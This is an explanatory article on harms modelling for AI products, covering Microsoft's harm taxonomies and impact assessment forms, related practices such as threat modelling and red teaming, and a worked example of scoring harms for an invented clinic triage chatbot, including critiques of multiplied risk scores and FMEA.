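# Harms modelling in AI development: how teams identify, rank and record potential harms before release

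## What harms modelling is and how it differs from related practices

Harms modelling is a structured exercise in which a team building an AI system works out whom the system could hurt, how badly and how often, and decides before release what to do about it. The name comes from Microsoft, which published an exercise called Harms Modeling for product teams. Others do similar work under different names. Safety engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, and the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models write step-by-step accounts of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Most of these organisations also publish documents describing their data and models. Whether practitioners value harms modelling less than this documentation is an open question, and answering it requires distinguishing clearly between the practices.

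### Harm, hazard, risk and the people affected

Suppose a company sells a phone app that examines a photograph of a mole and advises the user whether to see a doctor. A woman with an early melanoma photographs it, the app finds nothing suspicious, and her treatment starts eight months late. The harm is the damage to her health. According to *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024), most writing on algorithmic harm never defines the word. Writers who do define it usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to an interest and held that people have an interest in anything whose condition leaves them better or worse off.

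The definition is useful but has known problems. It compares a person's situation with what would have happened otherwise, so it does not count a user as harmed by the app's false reassurance if they would never have seen a doctor anyway. A team should probably still list that user. People can also grow so used to a bad situation that they don't notice a setback anyone else would see. Diberardino and colleagues acknowledge such problems but still find Feinberg useful, mainly because he distinguishes harming people from wronging them, which means treating them unjustly. A correctly chosen dose of radiation injures a cancer patient without wronging them, and an automated system that justifiably selects an employee for layoff still harms that employee. Both effects belong on a harms list, and listing them does not imply that anyone acted unjustly. The distinction is easy to lose. *What Comes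 After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adopted the setback definition and called it "normative", although Diberardino and colleagues had argued that harm need carry no moral judgement.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety terms, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and *AI Hazard Management* (2023) extends that definition to AI. In the mole app, the hazard might be a model that performs worse on dark skin because its developers trained it mostly on photographs of pale skin. This hazard exists from the first day, whether or not it has hurt anyone. *Name it to tame it*, from the intergovernmental organisation OECD, instead defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an "AI incident" as an event that did. Under that definition, a wrong answer to a user who went to the doctor anyway is a hazard, roughly what an airline would call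 a near miss.

Risk combines severity (how bad a harm would be) with likelihood (how probable it is). The EU's AI Act defines risk this way, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the same definition for safety engineering. Late treatment of a melanoma is a severe harm because it can kill. Harms to fundamental rights, which the Act also covers, are harder to score because there is no obvious scale for comparing a loss of privacy with a late diagnosis.

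Likelihood can mean the probability of the hazard or the probability of the resulting harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses it for the hazard. The paper's example is a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups, rated "critical" for severity and "occasional" for likelihood, which means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. The AI Act refers to the probability of the harm. In the mole app the two probabilities differ, because some users will see a doctor whatever result the app gives. Two colleagues scoring "likelihood" can therefore be estimating different events.

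Even a rare failure can happen often in a widely used product. If people submit a million photographs a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses happens ten times a day. Khlaaf multiplies probability by severity to get an index for each hazard. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that multiplying the two fails for very widely used products, because a tiny probability makes a grave harm look negligible. It advises setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to decide the kind of response.

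Stakeholders are the people who use the system or are affected by it. For the app, they include the user, the dermatologist whose clinic fills with healthy but worried visitors, the patients who wait longer as a result, and the people whose photographs went into the training data. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* defines stakeholders more broadly, to include the project's sponsors and builders, future generations, and places such as historic buildings. It also lists marginalised populations separately, because they often bear consequences that nobody else does.

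### What the exercise produces, and when

A finished harms model is a ranked list of harms with a planned response to each. A sample table from Microsoft rates types of harm as low, moderate or high. Privacy loss, emotional distress and manipulation are rated high, and economic loss is rated low. According to a note, the ratings are qualitative and help the team decide which safeguards come first. An entry for the mole app might list late treatment after a missed melanoma, rate it high, and commit the team to measuring accuracy separately for each skin tone before release and telling every user that the app cannot rule out cancer.

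In general risk management, the closest equivalent to a harms model is the risk register, which many industries keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a store of risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans.

Microsoft places harms modelling after a team has settled the technology's purpose, uses and stakeholders. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) sets out a cycle of five steps: planning, design review, "harm modeling", adversarial testing and incident response. Harm modelling starts once a design exists and runs alongside training and testing. Galinkin argues that starting earlier makes the scope too broad to be useful, because nobody can say much about the dangers of a system that has no design. Some security specialists prefer to do the modelling before the design review, so that knowledge of the threats shapes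 the review, and Galinkin accepts that either order can work. Finishing before launch allows the team to release the product with safeguards in place, which makes it less likely that anyone suffers the harm. It also costs less, because the team need not take a live product offline to install them. If something goes wrong after launch, the team returns to planning and repeats the cycle.

### The origin in security threat modelling

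Software companies used a similar exercise, threat modelling, long before they worried about AI. A team studies a system's design and tries to foresee the damage that adversaries could do. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose as gaining awareness of future damage. Teams often work from a list of prompts, such as STRIDE, a well-known list developed at Microsoft. It covers six kinds of attack: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying that one did something), disclosing information, denying service, and gaining privileges one should not have.

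The head of Microsoft's Ethics & Society group recounts in *Responsible innovation* that colleagues could agree to prevent "harm" and later discover that each had meant something different. The team therefore set out to write a shared list of types of harm, and the essay presents the resulting harms modelling exercise as the "ethical equivalent" of threat modelling. The current version, which Microsoft calls an "informal framework for product teams", covers injuries, denial of consequential services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of democratic and social structures.

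Teams use threat modelling to work out how an attacker could damage a system, and harms modelling to work out how the system could damage people, whether or not an attacker is involved. Microsoft suggests four sentence patterns for describing a harm, and only one involves a malicious actor. The others cover a system that fails, a system that someone uses for an unplanned purpose, and a system that does exactly what its makers intended. For example, the mole app could be perfectly accurate and still send so many people to dermatologists that urgent cases wait longer. A team looking only for attackers or bugs would miss this harm.

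Khlaaf doubts that harms modelling should borrow from security. Khlaaf argues that security methods are poorly suited to studying harms because they are built to protect a system from its surroundings, while safety work protects the surroundings from the system. Khlaaf would start from system safety engineering, where analysts have long assumed that a system can meet its specification and still hurt people. Much of this objection does not apply to harms modelling as Microsoft and Galinkin describe it, since both adapted the security method to ask how a system could harm its surroundings. However, Khlaaf also cites literature finding that the scores security teams give to threats are subjective, and rating harms instead of threats as "high" or "moderate" does not make the scores less subjective.

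Threat modelling and harms modelling have since become more alike again. Microsoft's security staff write that threat modelling "has always focused on motivated adversaries" and that for AI it must also cover accidents, such as users trusting a wrong answer or applying it in a situation it was not meant for. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* includes user trust and the correctness of responses among the assets a team should protect. Frontier developers extend the term differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), "threat modeling" covers the plausible ways people could use a model's capabilities to cause harm. An engineer who reports doing threat modelling on an AI product in 2026 may therefore be doing something very close to harms modelling.

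### Impact assessment, red teaming and documentation

Three other practices sit close enough to harms modelling for people to confuse them with it.

An impact assessment is a form or review in which a team describes a system, its uses, the people it affects and the effects it expects. Microsoft (2022) publicly released its own template, which it described as the product of a multi-year effort. In the accompanying guide, Microsoft advises teams to discuss the questions together, write down the highlights, and document generously so that reviewers can help find mitigations. This advice is useful only while the design can still change. The form covers more than a harms model does, including intended uses, benefits and fairness, and is also read by someone outside the team.

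Red teaming means testing a working system by trying to make it fail or do harm. Khlaaf points out that the term has a narrower sense in cybersecurity, where it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and repel a real one. AI developers use it for probing a model until it produces something harmful. Both kinds of red teaming need a running system, whereas a team can model harms from a design alone. Red teaming produces examples of what the system did, which are stronger evidence of a problem than a harms model's conjectures about what it might do. A red team that finds no faults proves little, however, because testers who lack access or resources often miss them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

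Documentation is the written record of data, models and systems, and three forms are common. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A model card is a short document, published with a model, that states the model's intended uses, performance and limitations. A system card does the same for a whole system, including the safeguards around the model, and can run to many pages for frontier systems. Most of the content in these documents is fact that somebody on the project already knows or can measure. Harms modelling requires more imagination, because the team has to identify potential harms before release.

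| Practice | Input | Timing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms modelling | A design, its uses and its stakeholders | From design until release | Ranked list of possible harms with planned responses |
| Threat modelling | A design and a picture of likely attackers | From design onwards | List of threats with countermeasures |
| Impact assessment | A description of the system, its uses and the people affected | Before release, while the design can change | Completed form for reviewers |
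| Red teaming | A working system and instructions to testers | Once the system runs | Examples of failures and harmful outputs |
| Documentation | Facts about data, training and test results | Throughout, with publication usually at release | Datasheet, model card or system card |

In practice the rows overlap. Microsoft's impact assessment has a section where the team lists stakeholders and the potential benefits and harms for each, followed by a section on adverse impact. A team that completes both sections properly has done most of a harms model, even if it calls the work something else.

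A red team can also use a harms list to decide where to look. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) generated tester instructions for its simulations from a set of defined risk areas, including physical harm and self-harm. It also reproduces instructions from real exercises, including one at the South Korean university KAIST that told participants to think of stereotypes and then get a prejudiced answer from the model. Instructions can change which risks a red team covers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a harm that the team never listed may go untested.

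Documentation overlaps with harms modelling both before and after the exercise. Galinkin puts datasheets and model cards in the design review, where they record known problems before the team starts modelling harms. Developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a model card or system card, and findings from the harms modelling fit naturally in its limitations section. A reader of the mole app's model card could not tell whether the line "less accurate on dark skin" came from a harms model, a red-team report or a routine accuracy test.

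This makes survey results hard to interpret. If a questionnaire has separate boxes for harms modelling, impact assessment and documentation, an engineer who spent two afternoons arguing with colleagues about who might get hurt, then typed the conclusions into a company form, could accurately tick any of the three. If the engineer found the discussions valuable but credits "documentation", the survey will attribute the benefit of harms modelling to documentation. Someone who resents filling in a long compliance form may likewise give "harms modelling" a low rating when they disliked only the form.

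## How a team lists, ranks and records harms

Microsoft has published the questions, list of harms and forms for its version of the exercise, so anyone can follow it from start to finish. In an invented example, with invented harms and scores, a company is building a chatbot that patients can message on a medical clinic's website. The chatbot asks a few questions and sorts each message into one of three queues. A nurse phones patients in the urgent queue within the hour, a doctor answers the routine queue within two working days, and the reception desk handles forms and appointments.

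### From a purpose to a set of ratings

The team starts with the chatbot's purpose, getting urgent messages to a nurse sooner, and its use cases, such as a patient describing a symptom or a parent writing about a child. It then identifies the stakeholders. Microsoft has the team ask what each group values, how it should benefit and how the technology could hurt it, first for customers and then for everyone else. The distinction matters here because the clinic is the customer and pays for the chatbot, but its patients are most likely to be harmed.

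The team then turns its vague worries into specific harms with Microsoft's four sentence patterns. For the clinic, the results might read:

- Intended use: if the clinic takes most messages through the chatbot and shortens its telephone hours, patients without internet access could wait longer for care.
- Unintended use: if a patient reports chest pain to the chatbot instead of calling an ambulance, the patient could die waiting for a reply.
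- System error: if the chatbot misreads an urgent message from someone writing in a second language, that patient could go without treatment for days.
- Misuse: a controlling partner could open the message history and learn of a pregnancy.

One person can write such sentences alone, though Microsoft would prefer a group of developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers. These people all help build the product, and they would probably miss harms that a nurse who has answered the clinic's phone for ten years would think of.

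A team that runs out of ideas can turn to Microsoft's *Types of harm*, which has 39 entries in ten groups under four areas. Each entry has a short description, some questions and an example.

| Area | Groups of harm | A question for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of injury | Physical injury; emotional or psychological injury | When might patients trust the chatbot although they need a nurse? |
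| Denial of consequential services | Opportunity loss; economic loss | Who will struggle to get care without a smartphone? |
| Infringement of human rights | Loss of dignity, liberty or privacy; environmental impact | Who else can read the messages, and how long does the clinic keep them? |
| Erosion of democratic and social structures | Manipulation; social detriment | Will receptionists lose the knack of recognising an emergency by phone? |

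Some of the questions might never occur to a team. Under "loss of effective remedy", Microsoft asks how people could contest a decision the technology makes. Patients in the clinic's routine queue may not know the queue exists, so they might be unable to object to being in it.

The list also mixes harms with their causes. It puts "inadequate fail-safes" under physical injury and "predictive policing" under loss of liberty, but the first is a design fault and the second is a use of technology. In *List of Harms*, Weerts adapted Microsoft's list, regrouped it by the moral value at stake, and gave hazards and harms separate columns. For example, "lacking accuracy" is a hazard and "injury" is the harm. Separating them matters because a clinic team that writes down only "inadequate fail-safes" has not yet worked out who could be hurt.

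After listing the harms, the team rates each type on four factors: severity, scale (how widely the effect could spread across a population), probability, and frequency (how often the same person or group would experience it). Longer telephone waits at the clinic would be mild, widespread, almost certain and repeated with every call. A missed heart attack would be extremely severe but improbable, and would happen to one person once. Microsoft gives no formula for combining the four ratings. The team uses them to set priorities, seeks more information from the stakeholders it believes are at risk, and uses what it learns in data collection, system design and product documentation.

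### Which version is current

An older Microsoft overview offered three tools as "an early-stage practice for feedback and learning": Harms Modeling, a role-playing game called Judgment Call, and a discussion format called Community Jury. The current overview keeps harms modelling but replaces the other two with documents describing the capabilities and limitations of Microsoft's products. The four areas of harm have not changed, so a team that learned the exercise from the older page can still use it the same way.

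Microsoft also publishes two shorter guides that overlap with the exercise. One of them, *Identify potential harms*, is part of its teaching material on generative AI and has four steps: identify harms, prioritise them, test for them, and document the results. It replaces the four rating factors with two, likelihood and impact. It also adds a testing step, so a team can use what its red team finds to correct its first guesses about likelihood.

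The other guide, Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, is for product teams and has six categories: inaccurate, incomplete, biased, unsafe and non-transparent output, plus overreliance, which means accepting the AI's output without checking it. These categories suit someone reviewing a chatbot's replies, but they are a poor substitute for the four areas because they cover only defects in the output and how users respond to them. They leave out harm to people who never use the chatbot, such as patients who wait longer on the phone.

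### The same work as a form

All of this guidance is optional, but Microsoft's product teams also have to meet the company's internal Responsible AI Standard, the second version of which required them to complete an impact assessment. Microsoft published the form as the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022). The team fills in a table of stakeholders, benefits and harms for each intended use, and other boxes cover misuse and predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives. The team then gathers all the harms into a final table, matches each one to a requirement in the Standard (a "Goal") and writes down its first ideas for mitigation.

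Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) includes a completed example of the form for an invented hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay and helps staff allocate beds. The imaginary team lists emergency patients and scheduled surgery patients separately, because the model predicts less accurately for emergencies. It also realises that patients on low incomes may have had short stays for financial reasons. A model trained on their records would predict short stays for similar patients and could leave them without a bed they need. The team matches this harm to the Goal on allocating resources. It plans to compare predictions for low-income patients with those for everyone else, and to reconsider the design if it finds a gap. Finding this harm requires knowing why poorer patients go home early, which admission and discharge dates don't show.

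The guide has ten prompts for finding stakeholders, from end users to bystanders, and advises naming at least one person or group for each. Its prompts for harms follow the Goals in the Standard. This makes mitigation easier, since most harms have a ready-made response, but it also steers the team towards harms the company has already considered. The only prompt for accessibility is to consult the accessibility standards. A clinic team that did only that might not ask what happens to a blind patient whose screen reader skips the chatbot's question about chest pain.

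The form has no columns for severity, likelihood, the person responsible for a harm, or the risk that remains after mitigation. Teams do much of the prioritising by answering three yes-or-no questions about "Sensitive Uses", which cover whether the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. If any answer is yes, the team reports the system to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The clinic chatbot would qualify because it affects access to healthcare. The three questions match three of the four areas in harms modelling. The fourth, erosion of democratic and social structures, has no question of its own, so a team worried about it would have to present it as a human rights problem to get the same review.

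Before development begins, the manager in charge checks that the form is complete, and reviewers confirm that people with different expertise contributed. The team revisits the form at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

This public form predates the current Standard, which Microsoft "re-engineered" over the past year, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Some requirements now apply to every model, platform or application, and others only in particular scenarios, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. A central catalogue tracks dozens of risks. It is linked to Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, which grades security faults and harmful content, so that teams can use matching categories before and after release. A new chapter covers AI applications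 that Microsoft buys from others and deploys. Teams working under that chapter assess the likelihood and potential impact of the risks they identify, then record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead; the 2022 form had no place for any of this.

Microsoft has also changed its intake process. An employee answers a few factual questions, and a tool selects the relevant requirements. The appeal is easy to see, since Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. But fixed questions can only pick up risks that their writers foresaw. Microsoft tries to keep the catalogue up to date with findings from threat modelling, red teaming, customer feedback and incidents.

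One case Microsoft describes is similar to the clinic chatbot. Copilot Health answers people's health questions using their medical records and data from wearable devices. Its team worried that users would leave out the most important detail, so they designed the product to ask follow-up questions. For example, someone with calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, although calf pain after a long flight can mean a blood clot. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate the product before a limited release to American adults in May 2026.

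### What a list brings to mind, and what it leaves out

Microsoft's four areas mostly sort harms by what a person or a society loses. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, produced a different arrangement after reviewing 172 articles and frameworks, mainly from computing research. They ended up with five categories:

- Representational harms: a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a social group.
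- Allocative harms: a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans, from groups that are already disadvantaged.
- Quality-of-service harms: a system works worse for some groups than for others.
- Interpersonal harms: technology damages relations between people or communities, for example by making harassment easier.
- Social system harms: effects on society as a whole, such as growing inequality.

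At the clinic, the quality-of-service category would prompt a team to consider patients who write in a second language. Shelby and colleagues include extra labour among these harms, which would cover a patient who has to rewrite a message three times before the chatbot understands it. Microsoft's list of 39 has no entry devoted to a system that works less well for some people, but it opens with physical injury, which has no heading of its own among the five categories. A team using only the five might discuss fairness at length before considering a physical harm such as a heart attack.

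Both lists offer some help with harms to groups, which are easy to miss when a team pictures one user at a time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision making Charts* (2025) separate individual harms from collective ones. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) gives the example of an exercise-tracking app whose aggregated, anonymous data can show where military personnel train, which is dangerous even if no individual is named. The clinic could create a similar problem if it published anonymous counts of message topics by neighbourhood and one small street stood out for questions about HIV.

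Some lists draw on records of past harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) combined existing taxonomies with a large collection of documented incidents, and its developers had members of the public try out the categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts incidents into 13 categories of harm and rates each on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories came from an earlier taxonomy by the research centre CSET. MIT added child sexual exploitation, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and psychological harm, so a team using the list now has a category for a chatbot that deepens someone's depression.

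Drawing on real incidents ties a list to harms that have happened, but skews it towards those that make news. MIT warns that its ratings apply to single incidents and so miss harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. Incident records would also miss the clinic's longer telephone waits, because nobody reports twenty minutes on hold as an incident.

Teams can also adapt a list, and Microsoft encourages them to add their own categories. For example, C2PA is a group that develops a technical standard for recording where digital media came from. Its *Harms Modelling* combines Microsoft's framework with a method for human rights assessment and emphasises communities that already face similar harms. SCSP's *Appendix 1 Harm Benefit Category Tables* use categories close to Microsoft's, add benefits, and let users decide how much weight to give each category in their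 sector. A clinic would presumably give physical injury more weight than a music service would.

Even a good list can narrow a discussion as well as widen it. Shelby and colleagues call this a paradox of their own taxonomy, which makes a team less dependent on what the people in the room happen to think of but can also hinder their imagination. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research that raises a more political worry, that a checklist confines criticism to the items on it and makes broader objections seem illegitimate. Someone at the clinic might ask whether software should be sorting sick people at all. That question is not on Microsoft's list, and a chair who is short of time could refuse to discuss it. A simple precaution is for everyone to write down the harms they can think of before opening a published list. Researchers can test whether lists improve what people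 find, and some have compared Microsoft's guide with other tools in experiments.

### Asking the people affected, or imagining them

Microsoft created Community Jury to help teams that know too little about the lives of the people they are designing for. It adapts the citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear from experts and deliberate on a question. The team recruits jurors who reflect the diversity of the community the product will serve. Engineers, designers and managers explain the product and answer questions, and a neutral moderator runs the discussion. Microsoft recommends allowing at least an hour and a half to three hours, so that jurors have time to absorb the material and work out solutions with the team. The OECD's *Responsible innovation toolkit*, part of a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, distinguishes the method from a focus group or market research.

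For the clinic, a jury might include a patient who rarely goes online, someone who looks after an elderly parent, and a patient who usually brings an interpreter. Any of them might mention that couples often share a tablet, which would change how the team thinks about message histories. However, a dozen jurors cannot represent every patient, and the company chooses both the jurors and the questions. Microsoft's description of the method also includes no requirement that the company follow their advice.

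A team can play Judgment Call without outsiders. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) presents it as a way to bring out ethical concerns through design fiction, meaning invented stories about a product in use. According to UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, players choose a product or scenario and identify the people it affects directly, affects indirectly or excludes. They then draw cards that include a rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle, and each player writes a review of the product in that stakeholder's voice. For example, someone at the clinic who draws one star, a patient's son and transparency might write, "My father thought he was talking to a nurse."

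The game lets people criticise a product in front of the colleagues who built it, which is hard to do in an ordinary meeting. But the reviews are fictional, and Microsoft says that the game does not replace user research. The head of its Ethics & Society group conceded that even a well-exercised moral imagination reflects the experience of the person using it. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) similarly treats the game as role-play and only Community Jury as engagement with stakeholders. Microsoft's current overview mentions neither the game nor Community Jury, so a team that starts there may finish a harms model without speaking to anyone who could be harmed, although *Types of harm* still recommends a Community Jury as a next step.

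### Scoring the clinic's six harms

Suppose the clinic's team has done all this and needs to decide what to fix first. It uses a common shortcut, scoring each harm's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores.

A severity score of 1 is an annoyance, 2 is a short delay or a bout of distress, 3 is an illness that lasts weeks longer than it should, 4 is lasting damage to someone's health or safety, and 5 is death or permanent disability. The likelihood score covers the harm rather than the sorting mistake, since most mistakes will hurt nobody. A score of 1 means less than once in ten years at this clinic, 2 is once every one to ten years, 3 is up to once a month, 4 is up to once a week, and 5 is more than once a week.

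| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who only use the telephone wait longer, because the clinic has shortened its phone hours | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The chatbot underrates an urgent message in a patient's second language, and the illness drags on for weeks | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| A prescription request lands in the wrong queue, and the patient waits two extra days | 2 | 4 | 8 |
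| A controlling partner reads the message history and learns of a pregnancy | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| The chatbot treats a harmless symptom as urgent, and the patient spends a frightened evening in hospital | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| A patient reports an emergency, the message goes to the routine queue, and the patient dies | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The death ranks last of the six harms, with a score of 5 (5 × 1), while the delayed prescription scores 8 (2 × 4). If the team had time to fix only five of them, it would speed up prescriptions and leave the fatal mistake unfixed. The delayed prescription also ties with exposing someone to a partner who may be violent, which is nearly as strange.

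Microsoft gives an example with the same structure, an AI assistant for cooks that might often suggest cooking times that are too short and very occasionally provide a recipe for a lethal poison. Microsoft leaves the team to rank these harms through discussion, with help from policy or legal experts if necessary, rather than by multiplying likelihood by severity. It acknowledges that the ranking may be subjective.

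### Why multiplication misleads

The scores are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, though multiplying the scores treats it as if it were.

Relabelling the five severity levels 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100 changes the ranking of the harms, even though the order of the levels and the team's judgments stay the same. The death moves from last to first with a score of 100, followed by the exposed pregnancy at 40, the second-language patient at 15, telephone waits at 10, the late prescription at 8 and the frightened evening at 6.

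The late prescription is as severe as the frightened evening and more likely, so multiplying the two scores ranks it higher whatever numbers the team gives the levels, as long as they are positive and keep the same order. But when one harm is more severe and the other more likely, the team can reverse the ranking by choosing different numbers. Multiplying is therefore dependable only where the team could already rank the harms by comparing their severity and likelihood directly. The same objection applies to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which safety engineers multiply three such scores.

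The team could try to replace the labels with real quantities. This is feasible for likelihood, because the levels correspond to rates. Suppose the death would happen once in ten years and the late prescription once a week. The prescription problem is then 520 times as frequent, so the death should rank higher if it is more than 520 times as bad as waiting two extra days for tablets, and most people would say it is. But the likelihood scores of 4 and 1 treat the prescription problem as only four times as frequent, so multiplying the scores misrepresents frequency as well as severity. The bottom level also gives the same score of 1 to a harm expected once in ten years and one expected once in ten thousand years.

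Multiplying the scores is quick, and it makes people commit to a view that colleagues can challenge. It also stops a team from looking only at the most dramatic harm. A ranking by severity alone would put the longer telephone waits near the bottom, even though they affect many patients every week, some of them frail. It is probably reasonable to keep the multiplied score as a rough guide and limit which decisions are based on it.

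A severity override puts any harm with a severity of 5 at the top of the list, regardless of its likelihood, and the product cannot launch until a named person has accepted the remaining risk. The team ranks all other harms by multiplying severity by likelihood. At the clinic, the death moves from last place to first, followed by the telephone waits.

Microsoft already uses rules of this kind. Under its guide for product teams, a design that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails automatically, whatever its total score. The Sensitive Use questions work similarly, because the answer depends on what a system could do to someone and hardly at all on how often. Microsoft's warning against multiplying for very widely used products is consistent with this approach.

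With enough ingenuity, someone can imagine a death from almost any product, so an override could put thirty fatal harms at the top of the list and make it useless for setting priorities. The team should ask for a believable account of how each death would happen. The override also treats a 5 very differently from a 4. A violent partner finding out about a pregnancy scores 4 in the table, but it could end in a killing, and a team under pressure to launch has a reason to leave the score at 4. When colleagues can't agree between 4 and 5, it seems safer to choose 5 and do the extra work.

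### A finished record

The clinic's team now writes up the harm that the override moved to the top of the list. Microsoft's 2022 form has no fields for an owner or the remaining risk, so the team adds them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A patient describes an emergency, the chatbot puts the message in the routine queue, and the patient dies or suffers permanent disability |
| People most at risk | Patients with unusual symptoms, patients writing in a second language, and anyone writing at night |
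| Causes | The patient omits a decisive detail, such as a recent long flight, or the model misreads the message |
| Score before mitigation | Severity 5, likelihood 1; the severity override applies |
| Owner | The chatbot's product manager; the clinic's medical director must also agree to the release |
| Mitigation | The chatbot shows the emergency number before the first message and asks about warning signs whenever a patient mentions pain, breathing or weakness. A fixed list of phrases sends a message to the urgent queue whatever the model decides. During opening hours, a nurse reads every routine message within two hours |
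| Test before release | Nurses select 300 past messages that described emergencies; the chatbot must send all 300 to the urgent queue |
| Remaining risk | Severity 5, likelihood 1. An emergency in unusual words could still go unread overnight. The medical director accepts this for a three-month trial |
| Review | After three months, after any missed emergency, and before the clinic adds a language |

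The score is the same before and after mitigation because the harm started at the lowest level of likelihood and couldn't be rated any lower. A reviewer who looked only at the numbers would conclude that the mitigation had achieved nothing. The description of the remaining risk is more useful, because the clinic can see from it that nights are the concern.

The test has limits too. If the chatbot missed one emergency in every hundred, it would still get all 300 right about one time in twenty. A perfect result is therefore good evidence only that the miss rate is below roughly 1%. The strength of that evidence also depends on how closely the old messages resemble the ones patients will write to a chatbot.

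Finally, the mitigation affects other harms on the list. A chatbot that sends more messages to the urgent queue will frighten more people who have nothing seriously wrong with them. If needless, frightening evenings in hospital happen weekly instead of monthly, the score for that harm rises from 6 to 8. Reading routine messages every two hours also leaves the nurse less time to answer the telephone, and patients without internet access already wait on the line. The team therefore has to score the whole list again before release.

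## Failure analysis methods taken from safety engineering

The clinic's list of harms so far contains what its team could think of with the help of Microsoft's prompts. Safety engineers rely less on inspiration because they work through a system piece by piece. Two of their methods have interested AI researchers. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), used by engineers since the 1940s, a team lists the ways each part or step can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a team looks for unsafe decisions by the people and machines that control a process. STPA grew out of a theory of accidents that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Both methods take longer than a brainstorm, and it isn't obvious that teams find enough extra harms this way to justify the time.

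### FMEA: every way a step can fail

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe FMEA in six steps:

1. List the parts of the system, or the steps of the process.
2. List the ways each one can fail, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often it occurs from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the check that could catch the failure and score detectability from 1 (the check will almost certainly catch it) to 10 (it almost certainly won't).
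6. Multiply the three scores into a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

Rismani and colleagues looked for failure modes by considering whether a step might not happen, happen only partly, go too far, or do something unintended. The arithmetic in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) needs no special software. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* used a spreadsheet so that non-technical colleagues could check the calculations.

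Two rows for the clinic chatbot, with invented scores, might look like this. Both concern the step in which the chatbot sorts a message.

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Severity × occurrence × detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency goes to the routine queue | The patient dies | The patient describes unusual symptoms in very few words | None until a doctor opens the message, up to two working days later | 10 × 2 × 8 | 160 |
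| A prescription request goes to the wrong queue | The patient waits two extra days for tablets | The patient mentions a symptom in the same message | Most patients phone to ask where their tablets are | 3 × 7 × 3 | 63 |

Occurrence here means how often the chatbot makes the mistake, whereas the likelihood scores in the team's earlier table covered how often someone came to harm. Severity times occurrence is 20 for the emergency and 21 for the prescription, so the emergency ranks well ahead only because of its detectability score. The main thing FMEA adds to a ranking by two scores is that it moves mistakes nobody would notice in time up the list.

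The detectability score can also mislead. Suppose a nurse starts reading every routine message within two hours, so the team lowers that score for the emergency from 8 to 3. The emergency's risk priority number falls to 60, just below the prescription's 63, although a missed emergency can still kill a patient.

Some hospital teams avoid this problem by flagging every failure above a certain severity, whatever its risk priority number, as the clinic's severity override does. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 analyses, 75% of which used FMEA. More than a dozen of the teams used such a rule. The task group that introduced FMEA to American medical physicists, for example, flagged the top fifth of its list and also every failure that scored above 8 for severity.

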